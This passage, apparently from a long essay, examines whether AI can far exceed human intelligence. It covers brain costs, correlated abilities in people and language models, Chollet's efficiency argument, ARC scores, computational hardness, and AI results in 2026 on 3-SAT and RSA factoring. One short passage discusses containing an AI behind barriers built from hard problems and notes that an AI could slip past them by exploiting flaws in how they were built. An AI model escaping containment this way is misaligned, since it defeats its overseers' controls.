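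Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *My Childhood Role Model* that the village idiot and Einstein, the two ends of the everyday scale of intelligence, have brains with the same parts. The difference between their designs is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. That is a good reason to distrust the everyday scale, but it doesn't show how much better than Einstein a mind could be, since nobody has measured intelligence above his level. *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blog post, similarly calls belief in a human-level plateau anthropocentric. People have often been wrong to place themselves at the centre of things, but that doesn't show where the ceiling is for any particular task.

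### What a human brain has to pay for

Better evidence comes from asking why human brains are not more capable. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, most of the known reasons involve the material brains are made of and the way they evolved.

A larger brain would need more food, produce more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright. Its regions would also be further apart, and nerve fibres carry signals slowly. Packing smaller neurons more tightly would shorten the distances, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Natural selection also favoured reasoning only where it helped reproduction. In a group, a likeable person can often rely on other people's intelligence and avoid the burdens of having more themselves.

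Designers can avoid or reduce many of these costs, although a machine has others:

| Limit on a human brain | What a designer can change | What still limits the machine |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 watts of power | Supply far more power | The price of energy and the need to remove heat |
| A skull that must fit through the birth canal | Add more hardware | Longer distances between the parts |
| Slow signals along nerve fibres | Send signals by wire or light | The speed of light |
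| Small neurons that fire at random | Detect and correct errors | Extra hardware and energy for the checks |
| Selection for reproduction | Train for the ability itself | Training goals that miss what the designers want |

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, but it uses that power less efficiently for some purposes. The essay acknowledges that brains still had strong advantages over supercomputers in many low-level tasks, mostly because so many neurons work at once. Kelly argued on similar grounds that imitating human thought in another material would cost too much. That may be true of copying a brain in full detail, but a machine can solve the same problems without thinking as people do, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

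A machine may also be able to switch between ways of working. Hoel pictured mental abilities as a set of sliders, connected so that raising one usually lowers others. If a better memory makes a person less creative, for example, that person can't turn it off while inventing something. A laptop, however, can run a chess program and then a photo editor without either making the other worse. Separate programs take up storage, and something has to choose the right one, but these drawbacks are usually much smaller than the loss of an ability. According to the essay, an AI would manage its own thinking in this way, which would make many trade-offs temporary. That is plausible for tasks that come one at a time, but less so for a task that needs two conflicting styles of thought at once.

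### What any finite computer has to pay for

Some trade-offs remain whatever a mind is made of. A memory of fixed size eventually fills up, and storing anything new then requires deleting or compressing something old. Moving data also takes time and energy. Light travels only ten centimetres in one tick of a chip that ticks three billion times a second, so a signal needs at least 1,000 ticks to cross a building 100 metres long. Fetching a number from main memory typically takes much more energy than multiplying it. A machine that must use all its stored knowledge at once therefore needs more time and energy the larger it is. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* concludes from limits of this kind that no single best design for a mind can exist, even in principle.

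A commenter on the reply to Hoel and Kelly raised a different kind of limit, from computer science and statistics. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, however intelligent its designer. Likewise, a pollster must question about four times as many people to halve the random error in a survey.

These limits are real, but they support Hoel less than they seem to. The bounds on sorting and polling cap performance at one task without making anyone worse at another. They also allow performance far above human level. A person who made one comparison a second would need about seven months to sort the million names, and an ordinary computer does it in about a second. Full memories and slow connections do force trade-offs between abilities, but engineers can add memory to a computer, though not yet to a brain.

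### Whether abilities rise together

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) recounts, and a single "general factor" accounts for much of it. If most gains in one ability came at the expense of others, people who did well on one kind of test would tend to do badly on other kinds. Hoel cited savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with others, but they are exceptions, and some of them function well in general.

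The correlation does not prove that trade-offs are absent. People who spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, because they have higher incomes, even though a pound spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, people could differ mainly in how much mental capacity they have, or in how well they use it, while each still faced trade-offs. Some minds would then be better than others at most things, which would be enough to answer Hoel's stronger conclusion.

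Language models show a similar pattern. *One Capability or Many?* reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. When *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90 per cent, although for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

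Other analyses divide ability into several factors. One, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three were still positively related, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Another analysis, of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, found eight factors. The number found depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep. Some pairs of skills also seem almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. A strong trade-off would produce negative correlations, and that study found none.

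These studies have the same weakness as the human ones, because the models differ in their budgets. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Size would then account for about 36 per cent of the differences in the factor, and newer training methods may account for more. The results are good evidence that larger budgets raise many abilities together, but much weaker evidence about what happens when developers with a fixed budget train a model harder on one subject. The benchmarks also cover mainly text and leave out skills such as grasping objects.

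### Specialists and generalists

Hoel wrote in 2017 that specialised networks were replacing human generalists. Since then, general models have taken over many jobs from specialised software. One language model can now translate, summarise and write code, which used to require separate systems. But specialised programs are still the strongest at chess, and they keep an advantage wherever cost matters more than versatility.

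Case and Danger give an example of such an advantage in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a program without neural networks for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. They consider this comparable to the top three scores of 2025 on the private puzzles, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. General models have since scored far higher, but a customer who needed only a few easy puzzles solved would have no reason to use one. The program and the previous year's winning neural network together scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination did better than either alone.

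That combination is a problem for the idea that specialists will keep a generalist in check. A general AI could use the specialists itself, as people do, and might use them better. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* predicts that people will build such a generalist for this purpose, because they will need help making sense of what their specialised systems produce. It also argues that people opposing a general AI probably wouldn't know which specialists they needed. The generalist might still not win, since its opponents could have general AIs of their own.

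Specialisation is now also proposed as a route to superhuman performance. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with Kelly that humans are not truly general, but they recommend that AI specialise in order to surpass humans. If this produced a collection of superhuman specialists, trade-offs between abilities would not have kept machines near the human level.

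### Uneven abilities

Kelly's more basic objection was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) likewise argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The most careful version of the objection is in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), which defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It argues that no single score could rank all minds, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them.

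Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and another scores 60 in both. The first system leads 65 to 60 if the two abilities count equally but trails about 57 to 60 if vision counts twice as much as mathematics, and neither weighting is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities next to failures that few people would make. Their example is images that look normal to people but that a program mislabels. They prefer the interpretation that the program responds consistently to features people cannot see, rather than that it understands nothing, and they compare its errors to human optical illusions. They conclude that a system's general intelligence can't be judged from one bizarre failure or from an excellent score on one test, such as an IQ test.

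This is a strong argument against a single scale, but it sets no limit on how capable a machine could be. A third system that scored 95 in mathematics and 80 in vision would beat the other two under any weighting. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares the objection to denying that machines can be larger than humans because "largeness" is ill-defined. A crane is larger than a person by height, weight or volume, so the choice of measure makes no difference. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as human and machine designs differ. Whether that would protect anyone depends on what those things are, since an AI that was bad at folding laundry could still be a formidable opponent in finance or computer security.

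### Chollet's ball

Chollet has moved from saying that intelligence is always specialised to saying that it is nearly as good as it can get. In an interview with Lex Fridman (AI Podcast Clips, *What is Intelligence?*), he repeated the view from his 2017 essay that "all intelligence is specialized intelligence". He made the newer claim in a social-media post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell replied on 10 April, apparently in 2026, and described the post as recent.

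In the post, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". It measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, in that further work changes little once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master some skill. If a person needs 125, they are already 80 per cent efficient, and a machine could cut the number of examples by at most a fifth. If the person needs 10,000, a machine could learn the skill from a hundredth as many.

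Chollet thinks humans are close to the optimum. He grants that machines will have more speed, more memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools such as notebooks and computers.

Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples, but argues that they do so only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. This argument uses Chollet's older view, that intelligence is always specialised, against his newer one. If the older view is right, a mind that learns efficiently on human problems may learn inefficiently on others. Towell also thinks notebooks cannot make up for a working memory of about seven items, because they store facts without letting a person consider them all together.

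A small working memory makes some patterns hard to notice without putting them out of reach. Suppose someone sets eight light switches at random, except that the number switched on is always even. Any seven of them look completely random, since all 128 settings are equally common, and the rule is visible only in all eight. A person can still discover it with a notebook by going through the switches one at a time and recording whether the number switched on so far is odd or even. A larger working memory doesn't fully solve the problem. If the rule applied to an unknown eight of 500 switches, there would be about 92 quadrillion possible groups, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost three years to try them all.

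Towell's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists had struggled to do for decades even with supercomputers. It shows that people using earlier tools were far from the limit of what was possible. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use. The example would then not refute his claim, but the claim would be less reassuring because it would no longer limit what machines can do.

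### Results on Chollet's own tests

As evidence of human efficiency, Towell wrote that people scored about 85 per cent on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and AI systems scored significantly less. Chollet began this series of tests to measure how well a solver handles unfamiliar problems. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a solver can combine familiar concepts in new ways, and Chollet planned ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system acts on its own.

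That gap has largely closed. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). At that time, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. The November figures in the table come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

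| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

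These results remove one reason to think people have a kind of flexibility that machines lack. They are much weaker evidence about whether machines can far surpass people. The designers chose environments that humans could solve, and scores stop at 100 per cent, so the test cannot distinguish a model that just matches people from one that is far better. The scores also do not measure Chollet's conversion ratio. Before the test, the models had seen vastly more data than any person, and a learner with more experience can score higher while making worse use of that experience.

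### Tests that could settle the matter

To test Hoel's principle fairly, developers could train several models with the same budget on different mixtures of subjects and check whether each gain in one subject came with losses in others. They could then repeat this with ten times the budget. If all the abilities rose together, trade-offs would still exist at each budget but would not stop machines from surpassing humans in every subject. Hoel's stronger conclusion would gain support if the losses grew with the budget, so that each larger model had to become narrower to improve at all.

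Chollet's claim needs a test on which people do not already score near the maximum. Researchers could give people and machines games with rules unlike any they have met, and count how many examples or moves each needs to reach a given standard. If a machine consistently needed a tenth as many as the best people, humans could not be near the optimum for those games. If successive machine designs levelled off close to the human figure, despite more computing power and better methods, that would be the first direct evidence that human intelligence is already near the optimum.

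## Whether hard problems leave little room above humans

While Chollet's claim was about how efficiently people learn, other sceptics argue from the difficulty of the problems. If the problems worth solving take exponential time, even an enormously more powerful reasoner can solve only slightly larger ones than people can.

### The case from Naam, Walsh and Adams

The technology writer Ramez Naam made this argument in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, an essay that Gwern quotes at length. His main example was modelling molecules by computer. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but the work is still hard because the number of steps grows much faster than the number of atoms. Naam listed the travelling salesman problem, quantum systems and some kinds of protein folding as exponential problems. He thought making a mind more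 intelligent could easily be another.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He granted that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that often work on problems whose worst case is intractable. But he thought heuristics could only get so good, so some classes of problem would be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence.

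Some limits of that kind have been proved, assuming that P does not equal NP. One example concerns formulas in which each condition involves three different variables and rules out one of their eight possible settings. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that no fast (polynomial-time) method can guarantee a fraction above seven eighths by any fixed margin, even when some setting satisfies every condition.

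The engineer Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, finds such results reassuring. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove bounds on "intelligence" because, unlike hardness, it has no technical definition. People already face hard problems everywhere, and he expects a superintelligence to face them too. He also suggests that engineers could use hard problems to build barriers around an AI, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers.

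### What a million times more computing buys

Suppose one machine can carry out a trillion steps in the time available, and another can carry out a million times as many. The table shows roughly the largest problem each can solve, for four rates at which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

| Steps for a problem of size *n* | First machine | Rival | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
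| 2ⁿ | 40 | 60 | 20 more |
| 1.307ⁿ | 103 | 155 | 52 more |
| *n*³ | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 times the size |
| *n*² | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 times the size |

The top row fits Naam's argument well. For 3-SAT, it describes a program that tries every setting of the variables. The second row shows the best proven rate for 3-SAT as of mid-2026, according to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Dominik Scheder set that record in 2021, and Jiang and Cai refined it slightly in 2026.

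Those two rows show that a million times more computing lets the brute-force program handle 20 more variables, while the better method handles 63 more on the original machine. Brute force would need a machine about nine quintillion times faster to match that. Naam's argument therefore limits what an AI can gain from hardware much more than what it can gain by finding better methods.

His chemistry example also depends on the rate of growth. Naam said that the fastest and least accurate methods take *N*² steps for a molecule of size *N*. At that rate, a trillion times more computing power can handle molecules a million times as large. A standard high-accuracy method takes about *N*⁷ steps, so the same increase can handle molecules only about 50 times as large.

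### Naam's less intelligent successor

Naam applied the same reasoning to an AI that designs better AI. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, so the process would stop almost immediately.

The figure appears to come from taking the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2. But this assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can design only another mind of intelligence 1, and the human team in the example, with intelligence 1, designed a mind of intelligence 2. If the same rule applies to both the team and the AI, the AI can design a successor of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. That successor can design one of about 3.4, and the sequence levels off at 4.

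One of Naam's readers built a spreadsheet using a model of this form, and Naam published it in a follow-up post. In the spreadsheet, intelligence levelled off under almost every kind of non-linear difficulty. The model can't show where a real AI would level off, because nobody knows how quickly the difficulty grows. If it grew with the tenth power of intelligence, the sequence would stop at about 2.2.

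Gwern's simplest objection is that an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort by copying itself. He also objects that Naam's model holds the amount of computing fixed. Under the square rule, each doubling of intelligence needs four times as much computing, which makes progress harder but doesn't end it. Warnings of an intelligence explosion also don't depend on it going on forever, since an AI that stopped improving at four times the intelligence of an expert team would still be far beyond people.

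### From hard problems to weak machines

Even if hard problems do slow every reasoner down, several more steps are needed to conclude that AI will have little effect on the world. Gwern sets them out as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger tasks than its rivals do.
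4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

The argument's conclusion is that if each AI has only small consequences, all of them together will too. Gwern thinks the reasoning is valid but that each of its premises is doubtful or false. For example, small rewards can compound, and a very large number of AIs could matter even if each were no better than a person.

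He also argues that the best agent's lead may be large even when everyone faces the same rate of growth. Complexity theory deliberately leaves out how long each step takes, and careful programming and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster. Comparing rates of growth can even rank methods wrongly at practical problem sizes. An exponential method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs fewer steps than a polynomial method that takes *n*¹⁰ for all problem sizes from about 2 to about 9,000.

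### Ways round a hard problem

Gwern mostly argues against the premise that useful tasks are hard in the relevant sense. A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to methods that find an exact answer on every input. People who don't need an exact answer on every input have several ways to avoid this difficulty.

A superhuman AI may face only **typical instances** of hard problems, which can be much easier than the worst case. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who turned planning problems into SAT formulas. One satellite-scheduling problem became a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses (conditions that a solution must meet). The number of possible settings of the variables has about six million digits, yet Rintanen's program found a solution in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice.

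Modern SAT solvers do so well partly because of a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a solver sets variables A and B to true, works out the consequences, and reaches a contradiction. It then adds a clause that forbids A and B from both being true. In a formula with 1,000 variables, that one clause rules out a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

**Approximation** helps when a nearly perfect answer is good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest. Guarantees made in advance are much weaker. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that in 1976 Christofides and Serdyukov separately found a fast method whose tours are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that going directly between two cities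 is never longer than going through a third. In 2020 another team improved the guarantee, but only by one part in 10³⁶.

Approximation also partly supports the sceptics. If existing software comes within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest world tour, a superintelligence could shorten a 1,000-kilometre stretch by less than half a kilometre on average. Gwern replies that shipping companies' profit margins are so thin that saving even one or two per cent would give one of them a major advantage. That is true where savings of that size are still possible, but in pure route-finding a superintelligence could do little better than people who use good software.

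**Randomness** can save time if a small chance of error is acceptable. A common test for prime numbers tries random values, and each trial has at most a one-in-four chance of missing a number that isn't prime. After 20 trials, the chance of a mistake is below one in a trillion. The 1.307ⁿ method for 3-SAT is also randomised. But most theorists believe that randomness never turns an exponential problem into a polynomial one, so it probably helps less than the other escapes.

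**Special structure** in a problem can remove a limit. The lower limit on the number of steps needed to sort a million names applies only to methods that compare names in pairs. A program can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 without comparing them, by going through the marks once and counting how many pupils got each mark.

Protein structure prediction is a more important example. A chain of 100 links that can each take three positions has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and finding the one with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

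Naam was right that protein folding is hard in general, and AlphaFold did not solve the general problem. But biologists mostly wanted to know about the proteins that living things make, which are far from random chains because evolution favours those that fold reliably. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and from related sequences in other species. Its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from.

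An agent can also **change the problem**. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Gwern lists similar ways the US National Security Agency has read secret messages without solving the mathematical problem behind a code, such as planting bugs in computers intercepted in the post and tapping the cables between data centres. This is a difficulty for Adams's barriers, because an AI behind a barrier made of hard problems would not have to solve them if it could find a mistake in how someone built the barrier.

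### Chess, Go and mathematical proofs

Machines sometimes beat people at a hard problem even though none of these escapes makes the whole problem easy. Chess and Go are the clearest cases. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that playing chess perfectly, on boards of any size, takes exponential time. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under one common set of rules. Unlike most claims about hardness, these results don't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

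Machines still beat the best human players easily at both games. To win, a player needs only to make fewer mistakes than the opponent, even on very large boards, where the proofs show that nobody can play perfectly. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson makes the same point about a conflict between robots and humanity. The robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not a way to solve NP problems in polynomial time.

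The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems would always be too hard for computers, so people who could push forward the boundary of such problems would never lack work. In the same passage, he named chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements so far. Gwern notes that these games have the same kind of hardness that Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians.

AI has since made similar progress in mathematics. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is an NP problem, because a proposed proof is easy to check, though finding one can be very hard. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prizes is for settling P versus NP. According to Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), theorists used to joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven, because they could then find proofs for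 the other six problems. By November 2026, AI had found formal proofs for several famous problems without relying on P = NP.

Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (2026), another post on the blog, that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October solved 372 major open problems, though the model solved under a tenth of the problems it was given. So finding proofs, although hard in general, left a lot of room above the best human mathematicians.

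### Problems that are hard in practice

Some problems are hard in typical instances as well as the worst ones, and for these Gwern goes too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AIs can do. Although Fortnow writes about Optiland, he gives real hardness more weight than Gwern does. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he imagines that a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No one knows a general method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

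An actual social network might be easier than this suggests. A program could delete everyone with fewer than 299 friends and repeat the step, since each deletion reduces other people's totals. But this fails on a network where everyone has thousands of friends chosen at random.

SAT has similar cases. Standard solvers that handle planning problems with millions of variables have long been too slow on random formulas with around a thousand variables, about 4.26 clauses per variable and no solution. They can also fail on a simple puzzle. A person sees at once that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with the basic style of reasoning behind these solvers, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, though solvers that can count show it easily.

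The pigeon example shows why it is difficult to establish that a problem is hard in practice. A problem can be out of reach for one style of reasoning and trivial for another, so the failure of every current program does not prove that all programs will fail. Secret codes are the strongest evidence that some problems are hard in practice, because skilled people have spent decades trying to break them and have much to gain by succeeding.

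### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, was one of the assumptions theorists had used to show that problems are hard. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. The 1.307ⁿ record was consistent with this because it equals 2^(0.386*n*). The hypothesis allowed further improvements to the constant but ruled out any method whose exponent grew more slowly than *n*.

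Two companies found such a method at about the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer could check. Other researchers published simpler versions within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes another from November.

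Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as finding one. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's algorithm works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of points, with a string of bits on the line between each pair of points and a table of numbers at each point. The number of solutions is a sum over every possible choice of the strings. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of simpler ones, merges groups of points, and repeats the process on the smaller network.

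Each extra level of merging multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 but squares the number of points the network needs. Starting from 16 points, two levels need 65,536 points and cut the exponent in half. Thirteen levels cut it to about a ninetieth, but the number of points then has nearly 10,000 digits. The exponent keeps shrinking without end, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly as the network grows.

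As a result, neither algorithm is practical. Majdoddin calculated the size at which Anthropic's algorithm would begin to beat the best earlier methods. For formulas with one clause per variable, that size was about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and he reduced it to about 2⁴²⁰ by improving the algorithm. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, his improved figure is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

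Majdoddin proved that Anthropic's algorithm, along with a broad family of others based on the same idea, can't help with general 3-SAT problems that have fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts that no version of Anthropic's algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning on practical problems.

### Which limits lost their support

Theorists valued the hypothesis because many other results depended on it. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives several of them. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of *n* people takes exponential time. A stronger version, refuted along with it, implied limits on much easier tasks, such as comparing two long strings of text. Fortnow points out that these limits may still hold, though the hypotheses no longer support them.

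The new algorithms do not speed up every NP problem. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. With 1,000 cities, recording each city's position in the tour takes about ten bits, so the formula needs at least 10,000 variables, and that tenfold increase more than cancels what the algorithms save.

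A small change to a problem can matter for the same reason. Suppose a city wants to watch every road using as few cameras as possible, placed at junctions. This is the vertex cover problem, and the refutation gives a subexponential method for it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds no such speedup for problems in which the chosen points must also form a connected network. The natural way to express that requirement in 3-SAT again adds too many variables.

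Most of the lost limits may need only a small correction. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method can reduce the exponent for SAT from the length of the formula, *L*, to a smaller fixed power such as *L*^0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their savings grow more slowly than any power of *L*. Brunner and colleagues proved that many of the limits still hold under the older hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

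Two more assumptions were overturned in the same month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and one that takes about *n*^2.9995 steps to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Theorists had expected that nobody could improve on the powers 2 and 3. An Anthropic model found the original argument. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constants, the new 3SUM method saves about one per cent of the steps.

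| Conjecture | What it says | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential time hypothesis | 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| 3SUM hypothesis | No method is faster than *n*² by any fixed power | False |
| Shortest-paths hypothesis | No method is faster than *n*³ by any fixed power | False |
| Unique games conjecture | Certain problems are NP-hard even to approximate | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems are easy to check but not to solve | Open |

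The proof of the unique games conjecture in OpenAI's October manuscripts is an example of AI confirming a limit. A simple rule for placing the city's cameras is to pick any road that no camera watches, put a camera at each end, and repeat until every road is covered. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. The conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to improve on that factor of two by any fixed amount. In the worst case, a superintelligence limited to polynomial time could therefore guarantee little more than a person following this rule.

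### Conjectures as limits

Before these results, Adams described complexity theory as a field of "settled theorems". He acknowledged that nobody had proved P ≠ NP but thought it was almost certainly true. Many of the theorems, though settled, show only that a problem is hard if some conjecture is true, and the conjectures often have much weaker support than the theorems.

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing several of the conjectures about two years before they were disproved. He published them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason for believing the 3SUM conjecture was that many people had looked for a faster method without success, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. For P ≠ NP, he also argued that a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every other problem in NP, a reason he found more compelling.

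Human experts' failure to solve a problem is poor evidence for a limit on superhuman AI. It shows what people could do in the time they spent, but the dispute is about whether a machine could do more. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong exponential time hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. For human computer scientists, that prediction held for ten years, until AI models began working on the problem.

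Sceptics could still reasonably reply that the false conjectures were useful in practice. A conjecture can fail for problems too large to write down and still hold for every smaller one. For example, anyone who assumed in 2025 that no new method would suddenly solve large, hard 3-SAT formulas would have been right.

Proving whether P equals NP would not settle how far an AI could surpass humans. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, or that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks handle all the problems people care about.

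The experts also disagree about when the P versus NP question will be settled. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He thinks that OpenAI's early October results brought a proof no closer and that nobody has a good approach to the problem. Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI might soon do centuries' worth of research in months, so Fortnow was in effect predicting that people would fail for centuries to find a proof.

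### Breaking longer keys without new mathematics

The refutation overturned theory but changed nothing in practice, whereas a series of code-breaking records a month earlier had practical effects without overturning any theory. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. The largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record that had stood since 2020.

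*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the help of an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with the help of Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. They needed no new theorem and did not change what is known about the complexity of factoring.

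The number field sieve, the best known method for factoring numbers of this size, is subexponential. By the standard formula for its running time, an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. If the only method had been to try every possible factor, the 67 extra bits would have made factoring about 12 billion times as hard, an increase that no engineering improvements could have offset.

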